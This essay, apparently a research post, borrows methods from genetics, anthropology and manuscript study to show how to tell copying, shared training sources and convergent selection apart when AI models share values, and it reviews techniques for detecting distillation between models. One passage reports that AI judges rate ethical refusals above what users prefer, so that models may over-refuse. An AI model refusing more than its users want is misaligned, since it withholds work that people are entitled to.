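It is also unclear how much these measured preferences affect behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work when an outcome they favour depends on it, and found no reliable effect. We may therefore learn from similar utilities how models answer forced choices, but little about how they will act.

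Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, found that how much models agree with each other depends more on how recent they are than on their size. The study compared the sentences that models picked out in 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. Chance-corrected agreement between two models rose from 0.056 for models from 2024 to 0.178 for models from 2026. The 2026 figure is 4.4 times the agreement between two readers.

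The models agree with each other more than individual readers do, and this extra agreement must be about something other than the taste readers share. Models that had learnt only that shared taste would also agree more than readers do, because they would leave out each person's quirks. But they should also match a reader better than another reader does, and no model detectably did. Distillation or similar post-training would fit, since both have grown in recent years.

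### Shared contractors, rules and staff

Developers can influence one another even when no model learns from another company's model. Scale AI, a firm that hires people to write and judge answers, has worked for both OpenAI and Google. If a contractor's staff write example answers that two companies train on, those examples are a common source. If the staff only rate answers from each company's model, the case is closer to convergent selection, though the same people apply the pressure to both models. Either way, agreement between the two companies' models is weaker evidence than agreement between models from companies with separate raters.

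Published ratings create the same link on a larger scale, because any developer can download HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. Bhatia and colleagues note that models often write the answers in popular collections and that another model often scores them. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did. Developers who rely on the same AI judge could therefore all produce models that refuse more than customers like. This would look like convergence even though the preference came from a single model.

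Companies also publish the rules they want their models to follow. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI organised its rules around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also asks for honesty, care for others, avoidance of harm and support for human oversight. This overlap is weak evidence that either company borrowed from the other, because most people would put honesty and avoiding harm on such a list. An unusual exception or odd definition in both documents would be much better evidence.

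Staff also take ideas with them when they change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had helped develop training from human preferences at OpenAI. A developer that borrows a rule from new staff or a rival's document still has to train its own model to follow it. The two models could then refuse the same requests for the same reasons without sharing distinctive phrases, so a search for copied wording would miss the connection.

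## How genetics, anthropology and manuscript study separate copying from independent origin

Two companies can each have good reasons to make their models refuse a request, so a shared refusal alone is weak evidence that one model copied the other. Researchers in older fields have faced the same problem. Geneticists look at the useless DNA around a useful gene. Anthropologists try to count how often a custom arose rather than how many societies have it, and editors of ancient texts compare the mistakes in surviving manuscripts.

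### The DNA around a useful gene

Like the lactase mutation, any favoured mutation carries nearby neutral variants with it as it spreads. Geneticists call the mutation's rapid rise through a population a selective sweep. Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, gradually separates the mutation from more distant DNA on the same chromosome, but nearby DNA is usually inherited with it.

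Lee and Coop (2019), in *Population genomics perspectives on convergent adaptation*, use this effect to work out how two populations came to share a favoured variant, building on their 2017 method. They consider the three possibilities that Fraser and Whiting list: separate mutations, interbreeding (gene flow), or a variant inherited from a common ancestor that selection later favoured in each population (standing variation). For AI models, these correspond to independent arrival, copying and a common source.

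Chance alone slightly changes a neutral variant's frequency in each population descended from a common ancestor. A nearby sweep changes it far more, because the variant becomes very common if it was on the chromosome where the beneficial mutation arose and nearly vanishes if it was not. *Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation* (Chaturvedi, Digumarthi and Setia, 2025) explains that neutral frequencies therefore vary more near the selected site than they would without selection. If two populations share the sweep, the same neutral variants rise in both, so their frequency changes also covary more there. If the mutation arose separately on different chromosomes, different neutral variants rise in each population and the covariance stays at its ordinary level.

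Lee and Coop express this with a coancestry coefficient $f_{ij}$, the probability that two copies of a stretch of DNA, one from population $i$ and one from population $j$, descend from a single copy more recent than the ancestral population. The frequency changes in the two populations have covariance $f_{ij}\,x(1-x)$. The change in population 1 has variance $f_{11}\,x(1-x)$, where both copies come from population 1.

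Let $y^2$ be the probability that recombination separated neither copy from the mutation during the sweep. Two such copies from one population must both descend from the chromosome on which the mutation arose. All other pairs keep their ordinary probability of a recent shared origin, so

$$f_{11}^{(S)} = y^2 + (1-y^2)\,f_{11}.$$

The value of $y^2$ is close to 1 beside the mutation and falls towards zero further away, where the effect disappears. If $f_{11}$ is normally 0.2 and $y^2$ is 0.9, the sweep raises $f_{11}$ to 0.92.

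Lee and Coop's formulas for two populations can all take the same shape,

$$f_{12}^{(S)} = k + (1-k)\,f_{12},$$

where only $k$ depends on the history. The table gives an example in which $f_{12}$ is normally 0.1 and $y^2$ is again 0.9. For standing variation, $r$ is the recombination rate between the neutral and selected sites, $t$ is the number of generations between the populations' split and the start of selection, $N$ is the population size and $g$ is the variant's frequency before selection. The example sets $e^{-2rt}$ to 0.8 and $4Nrg$ to 0.25.

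| History of the shared variant | $k$ | Coancestry between the populations near the site |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mutations | $0$ | 0.10 |
| Standing variation, selected later in each population | $\dfrac{y^2 e^{-2rt}}{1+4Nrg}$ | 0.62 |
| One sweep in a common ancestor | $y^2$ | 0.91 |

Gene flow during a sweep leaves a pattern much like the one in the bottom row. Lee and Coop tell the two apart by age. After an old sweep in a common ancestor, each population has had time to gather its own mutations around the site, whereas recent gene flow leaves the surrounding DNA almost identical.

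The method gives different results for different species. *The dynamics of introgression and parallel adaptation across North American Vitis species* applied it to 663 sweeps shared by pairs of grapevine species. Gene flow was the best explanation for 56 per cent of them, standing variation for 39 per cent and independent mutation for about 5 per cent. *Repeated genetic adaptation under demographic limits in kiwifruit* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributed nearly 90 per cent of its candidate genes to standing variation and 9.8 per cent to gene flow.

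In *The population genetics of convergent adaptation in maize and teosinte*, a model without selection best fitted 10 of 101 apparently shared sweeps. *Parallel and nonparallel genomic responses contribute to herbicide resistance in Ipomoea purpurea* examined a weedy morning glory and found that gene flow and standing variation explained the main region of its genome about equally well, so the method could not show which was responsible. Copying and a common source may be just as hard to separate in AI models, especially now that web text mixes human and chatbot writing.

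### Ancestral and convergent sweeps

Other statistics compare whole blocks of DNA. A haplotype is a set of neighbouring variants that parents pass on together. If a sweep makes one haplotype very common, two chromosomes drawn at random from the population will often match, with a probability equal to the sum of the squared haplotype frequencies. *Genomic Analysis Reveals a New Cryptic Taxon Within the Anopheles gambiae Complex*, a study of mosquitoes, extends this to two populations with

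$$H_{1X} = \sum_i p_i q_i,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the frequencies of haplotype $i$ in each.

Suppose haplotypes A, B and C have frequencies of 80, 10 and 10 per cent in one population. Two chromosomes from it match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.66$. If the other population has the same frequencies, $H_{1X}$ is also 0.66. If B is at 80 per cent there instead, with A and C at 10 per cent each, both populations are as uniform as before, but $H_{1X}$ is only 0.17.

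*Inferring Signatures of Positive Selection in Whole-Genome Sequencing Data* (Abondio, Cilli and Luiselli, 2022) describes SS-H12, a statistic that Harris and DeGiorgio designed on a similar principle to class shared sweeps as ancestral or convergent. It builds on an earlier statistic, H12, which adds the frequencies of the two most common haplotypes before squaring, so that it can also detect a sweep that raised more than one haplotype. SS-H12 uses both the overall haplotype sharing between two populations and the difference in each haplotype's frequency between them. One ancestral sweep tends to leave the same haplotype common in both populations, while convergent sweeps tend to leave different ones. A haplotype that crossed from one population to the other by interbreeding would also be common in both, so a high degree of sharing isn't enough to tell copying from common ancestry.

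### From chromosomes to models

In a model, the shared value takes the place of the favoured variant, and arbitrary features take the place of the neutral DNA around it. We could measure $m$ arbitrary features, such as stock phrases, in the refusals of two companies' models. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the rates at which the two companies' models show feature $j$, and $h_j$ is its rate in human refusals, the counterpart of the covariance between populations is

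$$C = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(a_j-h_j)(b_j-h_j).$$

Subtracting $h_j$ removes habits that both models took directly from human writing. A phrase that appears in 30 per cent of both companies' refusals and 2 per cent of human ones adds $0.28^2 \approx 0.08$ to the sum. If one company's models use it no more than people do, it adds nothing. If two companies separately trained their models to refuse, each company's models should have strong habits, but $C$ should be near zero.

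Finding the same favoured variant on different haplotypes in two populations is good evidence that it arose independently in each. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B show a similar pattern, since both refuse requests but use different stock wording. The evidence is weaker for models, because a developer can copy a tendency to refuse and then change the wording.

How similar two lineages look also depends on the level of comparison. Qin and colleagues found 2,092 genes associated with climate in both kiwifruit species, but the species shared only two of the individual DNA changes associated with climate. Likewise, two models may refuse the same broad category of request but differ on most of the exceptions.

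The greatest difficulty is that nobody has mapped which model traits developers pass on together. Geneticists can predict how quickly sharing should fade with distance from a selected site because they can estimate recombination rates. *rdmc* (Tittes, 2020), a software version of Lee and Coop's method, requires this rate as an input. Without a comparable measure for models, we can't tell whether a shared metaphor came along with a shared refusal or arrived by another route. Intuition is a poor guide, because in laboratory experiments student models picked up political opinions along with mathematics, and caution along with science answers. Researchers could start a map by training many students on one narrow kind of teacher output and recording everything else that changes.

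The software also needs at least three populations that have the favoured variant and three that do not. Some AI values may be so common that fewer than three unrelated lineages lack them. For example, every major developer's models refuse to give weapons instructions, so there is little to compare them with.

### Counting origins instead of models

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent in 350 cultures. He found that these institutions varied with a society's complexity, and concluded that societies shift from tracing descent through the mother to tracing it through the father as they grow more complex. The statistician Francis Galton objected that cultures also borrow institutions from one another and inherit them from common ancestors. Ten cultures that took a custom from the same source are closer to one independent case than to ten. Anthropologists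 now call this Galton's problem.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective number of cases. If any two of $n$ cases have correlation $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Rozado, for example, found that 24 assistant models leaned left on most political tests. If the correlation between them were 0.5, they would count as $24/12.5$, or about 1.9 independent models. Testing more models would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 2. Even 60 models would count as only 1.97.

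This makes a large difference to claims of convergence. If models were equally likely to lean left or right, 24 independent models would all lean left about once in 17 million times, while two would do so once in four. The right value of $\rho$ for real models is unknown, and 0.5 is only an example. $\rho$ should cover only resemblance due to copying and common sources. If we included resemblance produced by the pressure we were testing for, the correction would remove the effect we wanted to measure.

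Models from the same company are usually more closely related than models from different ones. When the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ varies from pair to pair, the effective number for a simple average becomes

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_i\sum_j \rho_{ij}},$$

with each model's correlation with itself set to 1. Suppose six companies each contribute four models, with a correlation of 0.8 within a company and 0.2 between companies. The 24 models then count as 3.2. Taking just one model from each company would give 3.0, so the other 18 add almost nothing.

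Geneticists face the same difficulty with related populations, and many of them now use a table of relatedness between every pair of populations instead of a single family tree. Lee and Coop point out that such a table can handle gene flow, which a simple branching tree can't. AI models need a table too, because one model can learn from several others. Researchers could fill it in using methods such as PhyloLM, which estimate descent from what models write.

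Once we know which models are related, we can count how many times a value and a pressure changed together. Suppose 12 models sold to businesses refuse to give medical advice and 12 made by hobbyists don't. If all the business models descend from one model that refused, the pattern may reflect a single change in that ancestor. If six unrelated companies each made their models refuse after starting to sell to businesses, the change happened six times independently, and selection by business customers becomes a much better explanation.

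Correcting for relatedness keeps us from mistaking one origin for many, but it doesn't show whether a particular model copied a particular value. To show that, we need features that the model is unlikely to have acquired except by copying.

### Shared mistakes in manuscripts

Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and made mistakes that later scribes often copied. Two manuscripts that agree on the right word may both preserve the original, but if they share a strange mistake, one probably descends from the other, or both descend from a lost manuscript that had it. A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying if two scribes could easily have made it separately. For example, when the same word occurs twice on a page, a scribe's eye can jump from the first to the second and miss everything in between.

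For models, an arbitrary feature can serve as the strange mistake. A feature that every sensible developer would want is more like the right word. To put numbers on the difference, let $c$ be the chance that a model takes a given feature from a suspected teacher, if it copied from that teacher at all. Let $q$ be the chance that it would show the same form of the feature without copying. A match then changes the odds in favour of copying by a factor of

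$$\frac{c+(1-c)\,q}{q},$$

and a mismatch changes them by a factor of $1-c$.

Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and each arbitrary feature has ten equally likely forms, so that $q$ is 0.1. If there was copying, the models match on a feature with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. If there was none, they match with probability 0.1. One match therefore favours copying by 5.5 to 1, and one mismatch halves the odds. If six features out of ten match, the combined factor is

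$$5.5^6 \times 0.5^4 \approx 1{,}730.$$

Now suppose that all ten features are useful, that the teacher has them all, and that 90 per cent of independent developers would also reach each one. A match on one feature has probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.95$ with copying and 0.9 without it, so it multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.06. Matches on all ten multiply the odds by $(0.95/0.9)^{10}$, or about 1.7. Sharing six odd habits is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than sharing ten sensible policies.

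To get the final odds of copying, we multiply the starting odds by these factors. If the starting odds were 1 to 100, six matches on ten arbitrary features would raise them to about 17 to 1 in favour of copying, while ten matches on useful features would raise them only to about 1 to 58. Three matches on ten arbitrary features would raise the odds slightly, by a factor of 1.3, and two would lower them.

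### Where the calculation can go wrong

The value of $q$ has to allow for a common source. Comparing time to a river is so familiar from human writing that two models that both do it give almost no evidence of copying, even if the choice looks arbitrary. A fondness for goblins is much rarer. If only one independent developer in a hundred would produce a habit, a match on it favours copying by 50.5 to 1. The best way to estimate $q$ is to look at models that had no contact with the suspected teacher but trained on similar human text.

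Deliberate editing lowers $c$. A company that trains on a rival's answers has a reason to delete the rival's name and catchphrases, much as OpenAI filtered out creature words. With $c$ at 0.5, ten mismatches out of ten would count against copying by 1,024 to 1, but if editing had reduced $c$ to 0.05, the ratio would be only 1.7 to 1. A lack of shared phrases is therefore weak evidence of independence unless we know that nobody cleaned the data. Features that are hard to notice are more likely to survive editing.

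Multiplying the factors also assumes that the features are independent of one another, both when there was copying and when there was not. If the six matching features are all parts of one formal writing style, and the four mismatches all come from one choice about layout, then we have only one match and one mismatch, and the factor drops from 1,730 to $5.5 \times 0.5 = 2.75$.

Biologists often meet linked features like these. *Determinants of selection in yeast evolved by genome shuffling* followed 105 DNA variants through an experiment and sorted nearly all of them into nine groups whose frequencies rose and fell together. That pattern suggests many variants spread because they were inherited along with a few favoured ones. Treating all 105 as separate evidence of what selection favoured would have greatly overstated the evidence. For models, we could check which features tend to occur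 together in unrelated lineages and count each such group once.

Many manuscripts have more than one parent, because a scribe could correct a copy against another manuscript. Editors call this contamination. It also affects models, because a developer can train one model on the outputs of several teachers. The model's features may then come from different teachers, and a family tree that allows only one parent will show the wrong source for some of those features.

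Even when the odds strongly favour copying, a match doesn't show which model copied the other, or whether both learnt from a third. Release dates help answer this, and so does a known cause at one developer, such as the reward at OpenAI that produced the goblins. Copied phrases also don't show that a model copied a particular value, so the most useful features are those closely tied to the value itself, such as an odd exception to a refusal rule.

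### A copied value can still be selected

Even if a model lineage got a value by copying, its developer may have kept it because raters or customers liked it. Biologists call the equivalent in nature adaptive introgression. *Rapid parallel adaptation despite gene flow in silent crickets* describes it as gene flow repeatedly bringing the same variant into new populations, where selection then favours it.

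Lee and Coop estimate how much of selection's work each population does for itself. In their simple model, the number of deaths that selection needs to take a variant from frequency $x$ to 100 per cent is proportional to $-\log x$. Most of the work thus happens while the variant is rare. Suppose selection raises a variant from 1 in 1,000 in one population, and interbreeding then brings it into a second population at a frequency of 10 per cent, where selection again takes it to 100 per cent. The share of the work that the two have in common is

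$$\frac{\log 0.001}{\log 0.001 + \log 0.1} = 0.75.$$

The second population copied the variant, but a quarter of the total selection still took place there separately. Lee and Coop say they are a little unsure how much this measure adds to existing ones. For models it is only an illustration, because training doesn't work by killing off carriers of a trait. But it shows why we should ask how strong a value was when the model first acquired it. If distillation alone made a student cautious in 10 per cent of cases and the finished model is cautious in 95 per cent, most of its caution came from later training.

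A copied value can also become common in a lineage without being selected for there. Lee and Coop note that continued migration alone can raise a variant's frequency. Similarly, a company that distils every new model from the same teacher would keep reintroducing the teacher's values, whether or not anyone wanted them.

A harmful trait can spread because its gene lies close to one that selection favours. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* describes monkeyflowers at copper mines, where a variant that kills hybrid offspring became common because it lay close to a favoured one. Someone who saw only its rapid rise might have concluded that killing hybrids was an advantage. The study also simulated the spread of neutral variants over the roughly 150 generations since mining began. Those that started at a frequency of 5 per cent could become common if they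 lay within 0.5 centimorgans of the favoured site, a distance at which recombination separates the two about once in 200 times.

We can test whether a copied value was selected by comparing it with arbitrary features copied from the same teacher. Suppose a student model copies its teacher's caution and 40 of its characteristic phrases, and the developer then trains several new versions without the teacher. If caution fades about as fast as the phrases, nothing seems to favour it. If only five phrases remain while caution holds steady or grows, something in the developer's own training probably favours caution. Persistence alone wouldn't show that a value was selected, because some training methods leave inherited values almost unchanged even when nobody rewards them.

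In a more direct test, the developer trains two versions of the student on identical teacher outputs, then includes caution in the reward for only one. If caution becomes much weaker in the other version, the reward was helping to maintain it. Because this shows only what a reward can do, we would also need to know that the company's real raters or rules reward caution in the same way.

### What each explanation predicts

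In the table, copying and common source refer to cases where a value spread without being favoured itself. If a model copied a value and the model's developer then selected for it, the value should fit the copying column in the first four rows and the convergent selection column in the last. A value learned from common human text and selected later can show a similar mix.

Timing is most useful when a pressure appears before any copy could have arrived. *Convergent Evolution During Local Adaptation to Patchy Landscapes* explains that separate origins are more likely in a widespread species whose members don't travel far, because each local population adapts by its own mutation before another's variant reaches it. Model outputs can reach a rival within days, which should make copying more common. But the opportunity to copy doesn't prove that copying happened, since the silent crickets adapted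 separately despite gene flow.

Lee and Coop warn that unrelated species may also develop the same trait because of constraints on how their bodies grow, even if the trait brings no advantage. Language models may likewise share some habits because they all learn by predicting text. These habits would look like convergent selection in several rows of the table, but a change in what raters or customers want would not directly affect them.

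| Evidence | Copying | Common source | Convergent selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary features | The student shares the teacher's odd habits, including recent ones, unless its developer removed them | Models share habits that are common in older human writing | Lineages share the value but have different odd habits |
| Timing | The value appears after the developer could have obtained the teacher's outputs | The value appears even in models trained before chatbots were common | The value appears after the pressure does, whether or not a teacher was available |
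| Base models | The value is absent unless the pretraining text contains model outputs | The value is already present, at least weakly | The value is absent or weak and grows in post-training |
| Unrelated lineages | Lineages without contact with the teacher lack the value | Lineages trained on similar human text have it | Lineages under the same pressure have it |
| Change of pressure | The value follows changes in the teacher, not in what raters or customers want | The value follows changes in the human text | The value weakens or reverses in each lineage when retraining no longer rewards it |

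## Measuring descent between models from what they write

To decide whether one model copied a habit from another, we need to know which models learnt from which. Developers rarely publish this, so researchers have tried to work it out from the models' text. Some build family trees of many models, and others test whether a particular model learnt from a particular teacher.

### Family trees from next words

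Geneticists estimate how closely two populations are related by comparing how common each variant of a gene, or allele, is in each of them. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, applied this method to language models. They treated a prompt as a gene and the token a model writes next as an allele. Let $P_1(a \mid g)$ be how often the first model continues prompt $g$ with token $a$, and $P_2(a \mid g)$ the same for the second model. A formula by the geneticist Masatoshi Nei then gives their similarity:

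$$S = \frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)^2\right)\left(\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a\mid g)^2\right)}}$$

The similarity $S$ is 1 if two models continue every prompt with the same tokens at the same rates, and 0 if they never write the same token. The distance between the models is $-\log S$.

Suppose one model continues a prompt with "the" 80 per cent of the time and "a" 20 per cent, while for another model the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. Then

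$$S = \frac{0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4}{\sqrt{(0.8^2+0.2^2)(0.6^2+0.4^2)}} \approx 0.94,$$

and the distance is about 0.06. If we added a second prompt, which each model always continued with a token the other never used, the similarity would fall to 0.35 and the distance would rise to 1.05.

Yax and colleagues made their prompts by cutting off lines of mathematical text or computer code partway through. A famous line such as "May the force be with" wouldn't help tell models apart, since every model finishes it the same way. They gave each model 128 prompts and ran each prompt 32 times. Models split words into tokens differently, so the team compared the first four characters of each continuation rather than the first token.

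A procedure called neighbour-joining turns the distances into a tree. It finds the two models that are closest after adjusting for their distances from all the others, replaces them with a branching point, and repeats until everything is connected. To check the method, Yax and colleagues took nine models from the Mistral family whose developers had published their parentage, and ran it on the five that had no descendants in the group. With mathematical prompts, it recovered the true tree. With code prompts, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place, so the method may be better at showing which models are close than which came first.

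The full study covered 111 open models, which anyone can download, and 45 closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. The trees mostly grouped models by family, but the results for closed models are less reliable because most chat services add hidden markers around the user's text, which means the open and closed models aren't continuing the same prompt. Only 14 of the closed models, all from OpenAI, avoided this problem. Yax and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, run directly, did not look close to the same model reached through Mistral's chat service, so they drew a separate tree for the chat models.

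Later methods have similar strengths and limits. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a tree from a different measure of how models behave and generally recovered both families and the order of release. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), models' outputs became less similar with each generation of descent, but relatives could still be told apart from unrelated models for two generations. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that software could easily separate some pairs of models from the same family, but did only slightly better than chance on others.

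### Why a tree can mislead

Two models can be close on such a tree without either having learnt from the other. The OPT, Pythia and Falcon families come from different organisations, but PhyloLM partly mixed them together. Yax and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training text, since all three families include models trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Anthropic's Claude 3 models resembled Google's on code prompts but not on mathematical ones. Yax and colleagues suggest that the two companies may have trained on similar code or on text generated by another model, but we can't tell which from similarity alone.

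A tree also gives each model only one parent. Suppose teacher A continues every prompt with one token 90 per cent of the time and a second token 10 per cent of the time, while teacher B does the reverse. A student that learns equally from both would use each token half the time. By Nei's formula, the student is at a distance of 0.25 from each teacher, but the teachers are 1.52 apart. No tree can show these distances, because the path from A to B can't be longer than the path from A to the student plus the path from the student to B. The same distances would arise if the "student" were the older model, and A and B had both learnt from it and drifted in opposite directions. Release dates would usually show which of these happened.

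Biologists use networks instead of trees for species that interbreed or exchange genes, as Solís-Lemus describes in *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks* (2026). Networks are at least as necessary for AI models, which can draw on several earlier models. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), Adhikesaven, Sun and Min wrote software that searches developers' papers, code and dataset descriptions for other models the developers relied on. It found 1,060 dependencies for four well-documented releases, in chains of up to eight steps. For example, the developers of OLMo 3 used Alibaba's Qwen3 32B both to write answers for preference training and to judge the model's answers in a later stage. These counts are minimums, because the software finds only what developers disclose.

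Adhikesaven and colleagues also point out that many uses of another model, such as filtering data or judging answers, leave little or no trace in the finished model's weights. Yet Tang and Yen showed that a teacher model can make a student model more cautious just by scoring its answers. A judge could therefore shape part of a model's character without any analysis of the model's text revealing it.

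### Comparing a model with its earlier version

We can remove some of the effect of common sources by asking how a model has changed. If both versions of a model learnt from the same web pages, habits from those pages will appear in both, and only habits acquired between the two versions will stand out. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, built a test on this idea. They collect answers from several candidate teachers and measure how well the later version of a model predicts each teacher's text, compared with the earlier version. The score for a teacher's answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

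$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y),$$

where $S$ is the later version, $R$ is the earlier one (the reference), and $\ell$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the answer's tokens. A lower $\ell$ means better prediction, so a high score means that the later version fits the teacher's text better than the earlier one did.

Suppose $\ell$ falls from 1.2 to 0.9 for teacher A's answers and from 0.8 to 0.7 for teacher B's. A is the more likely teacher, because $\ell$ fell by 0.3 for A and only 0.1 for B. The later version still predicts B's text better, but that may be because B writes more simply.

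Rawat and colleagues first tested this on students they had trained themselves. They combined four small models with three teachers and two sets of prompts, mostly mathematical, and kept the 19 students that had become better at mathematics. With four candidates to choose from, the method picked the right teacher for all 19. With $\ell_S$ alone, without the reference, it picked the right teacher for only two. The method also worked when they tested the students on programming questions, which were not part of the training. For one small model, training on 32 of a teacher's answers was enough for that teacher to rank first, and this held for all three teachers.

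Rawat and colleagues then tested the method on seven publicly released students, with ten candidate teachers, and again identified every teacher correctly. All seven students had learnt from DeepSeek-R1, so this is better evidence that the method can detect R1 than that it can detect teachers in general. When they hid R1's written reasoning and used only its final answers, they identified none of the seven correctly. The method did identify students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out its reasoning separately. The method therefore seems to fail when a student has learnt from reasoning that the tester can't see. Users of closed reasoning models often see only a summary of the reasoning, which makes those models' students harder to detect.

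Unusual instructions can also make a teacher harder to identify. When Rawat and colleagues made Llama 3.3 answer in a special format, they could identify it as the teacher for only two of four students. They could identify it for three after showing the candidate teachers some of the student's answers, so that the candidates wrote in a similar style.

In all these tests, the true teacher was among the candidates, which someone investigating a real model wouldn't know. Rawat and colleagues therefore looked at the gap between the two highest scores, and counted a model as distilled only if the gap was above a threshold. They tested equal numbers of cases with the true teacher on the list and with it removed, so guessing would be right half the time. When they set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, the test was right in 82.9 per cent of cases. When they set it without any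 students of the teacher in question, accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent. Under that second condition, a stricter version of the test wrongly named another model in 5 of the 19 cases where the true teacher was missing.

This is apparently because the size of the gap depends much more on the teacher than on the student. The method is therefore good at identifying the teacher from a list of candidates that includes it, but much less reliable at showing that a model had a teacher at all.

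### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three models whose teachers are unknown. They call the results a preliminary exploration, because real models may have several teachers and the candidates may have learnt from one another. (One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the work and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.)

The clearest result concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Compared with a preview version from November 2024, it fitted DeepSeek-R1's text much better than it fitted any other candidate's. R1 came out in January 2025, between the two versions, so Alibaba could have trained on its outputs. The preview version could already reason at length, so the result is less likely to reflect only a general improvement in reasoning.

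For DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much older and smaller model. A model that had learnt to reason at length, however it was trained, would probably predict other models' reasoning better than the reference. Reasoning models might therefore rank near the top even if DeepSeek had copied none of them.

The same objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. No suitable earlier version exists, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model, instead. DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers. OpenAI's o1 is also a plausible teacher, but its score is artificially low because OpenAI hides its full reasoning. Rawat and colleagues consider any conclusion about these models highly uncertain.

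### Unusual characters and planted marks

OpenAI's o1 and o3 use an unusually large number of special characters, such as typographic bullets and mathematical symbols. Rawat and colleagues based a second test on this. They made a copy of each o1 answer with every special character replaced by a plain code, such as "\u2022" for a bullet. Then they measured how much better a model fitted the original answers than the coded copies, again comparing a later version of the model with an earlier one. If the originals have a larger advantage in the later version, this suggests that the model has picked up o1's characters.

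| Model tested | Earlier model used as reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four students trained on o1's answers | Each student before training | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Gemma 3 12B (control) | Gemma 2 9B | 0.037 |
| Two versions of Gemma 3 27B (controls) | Gemma 2 27B | 0.007 |
| Six other Llama and Gemma controls | Previous generation | −0.073 to 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |
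| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |

All four known students had a clear positive gap, but so did three Gemma 3 models that Rawat and colleagues had included as controls because they did not expect Gemma to have learnt from o1. The largest gap among the controls was about two-thirds the size of the smallest gap among the known students. Either Google's models had some contact with text from o1, or models can develop a preference for special characters in other ways.

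DeepSeek-R1's gap is about 13 times the largest gap among the known students. An effect so much larger than that of deliberate training on o1 may have another cause. R1's reference was an older model, and newer models may handle special characters better. The controls don't rule this out, because each had a reference only one generation older. GPT-OSS would not show copying between companies in any case, since OpenAI made both it and o1. Rawat and colleagues regard the test as a cue rather than evidence that can stand alone.

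A company can avoid much of this uncertainty by planting a mark in its model's outputs. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a secret key to put a share $\gamma$ of all tokens on a "green list", which changes with the preceding words. The teacher slightly favours green tokens, and a student trained on its text learns to do the same. If the student chooses green tokens at a rate $g$ over $n$ prompts, the probability of a rate that high without any contact with the marked text is at most

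$$e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

If half of all tokens are green and a student chooses them 53 per cent of the time over 5,000 prompts, this probability is about 1 in 8,000.

A random key is an ideal arbitrary feature because human writing doesn't favour its green tokens, and neither do raters or customers. A common source or convergent selection therefore can't explain a match. The method of Xu and colleagues also chooses which tokens to favour by estimating what a student would learn from them, so the mark lowers quality less. At the same accuracy on a mathematics test, the typical probability of a chance match was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an older method. But only the holder of the key can run the test, and nobody can add a mark to text already in circulation. Rawat and colleagues also cite work in which further training weakened or removed such marks.

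### Wrong names and shared words

Chatbots sometimes say that another company made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) found that most such claims named companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Journalists and users have posted many conversations with these companies' chatbots online, so a model could learn the wrong name in pretraining without deliberate distillation. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) mentions this possibility and adds that a model may make up an answer.

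The same paper shows that the clue can also miss known cases. Microsoft designed its Phi-4 model to learn from OpenAI's GPT, but Phi-4 did not get the highest score for confusion about its identity. It mostly answered that Microsoft had made it, alone or with OpenAI. A developer can easily correct the name a model gives for itself, so the answer alone, whether right or wrong, is weak evidence about descent.

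Stock phrases can be more distinctive. In 200 answers to mathematics questions, Llama 3.3 always used numbered "Step" headings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33 per cent of its answers, and the QwQ preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5 per cent. These phrases identify their models fairly well, but Rawat and colleagues note that a developer can suppress them by giving the teacher a different answer template.

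How much evidence a single word provides depends on how rare it is. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, and also to "pick a word". When the category was trees, 95 per cent of answers were "oak". When the prompt was "pick a word", 46 per cent were "serendipity". In 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer accounted on average for 69 per cent of the models' answers, but only 36 per cent of people's first answers.

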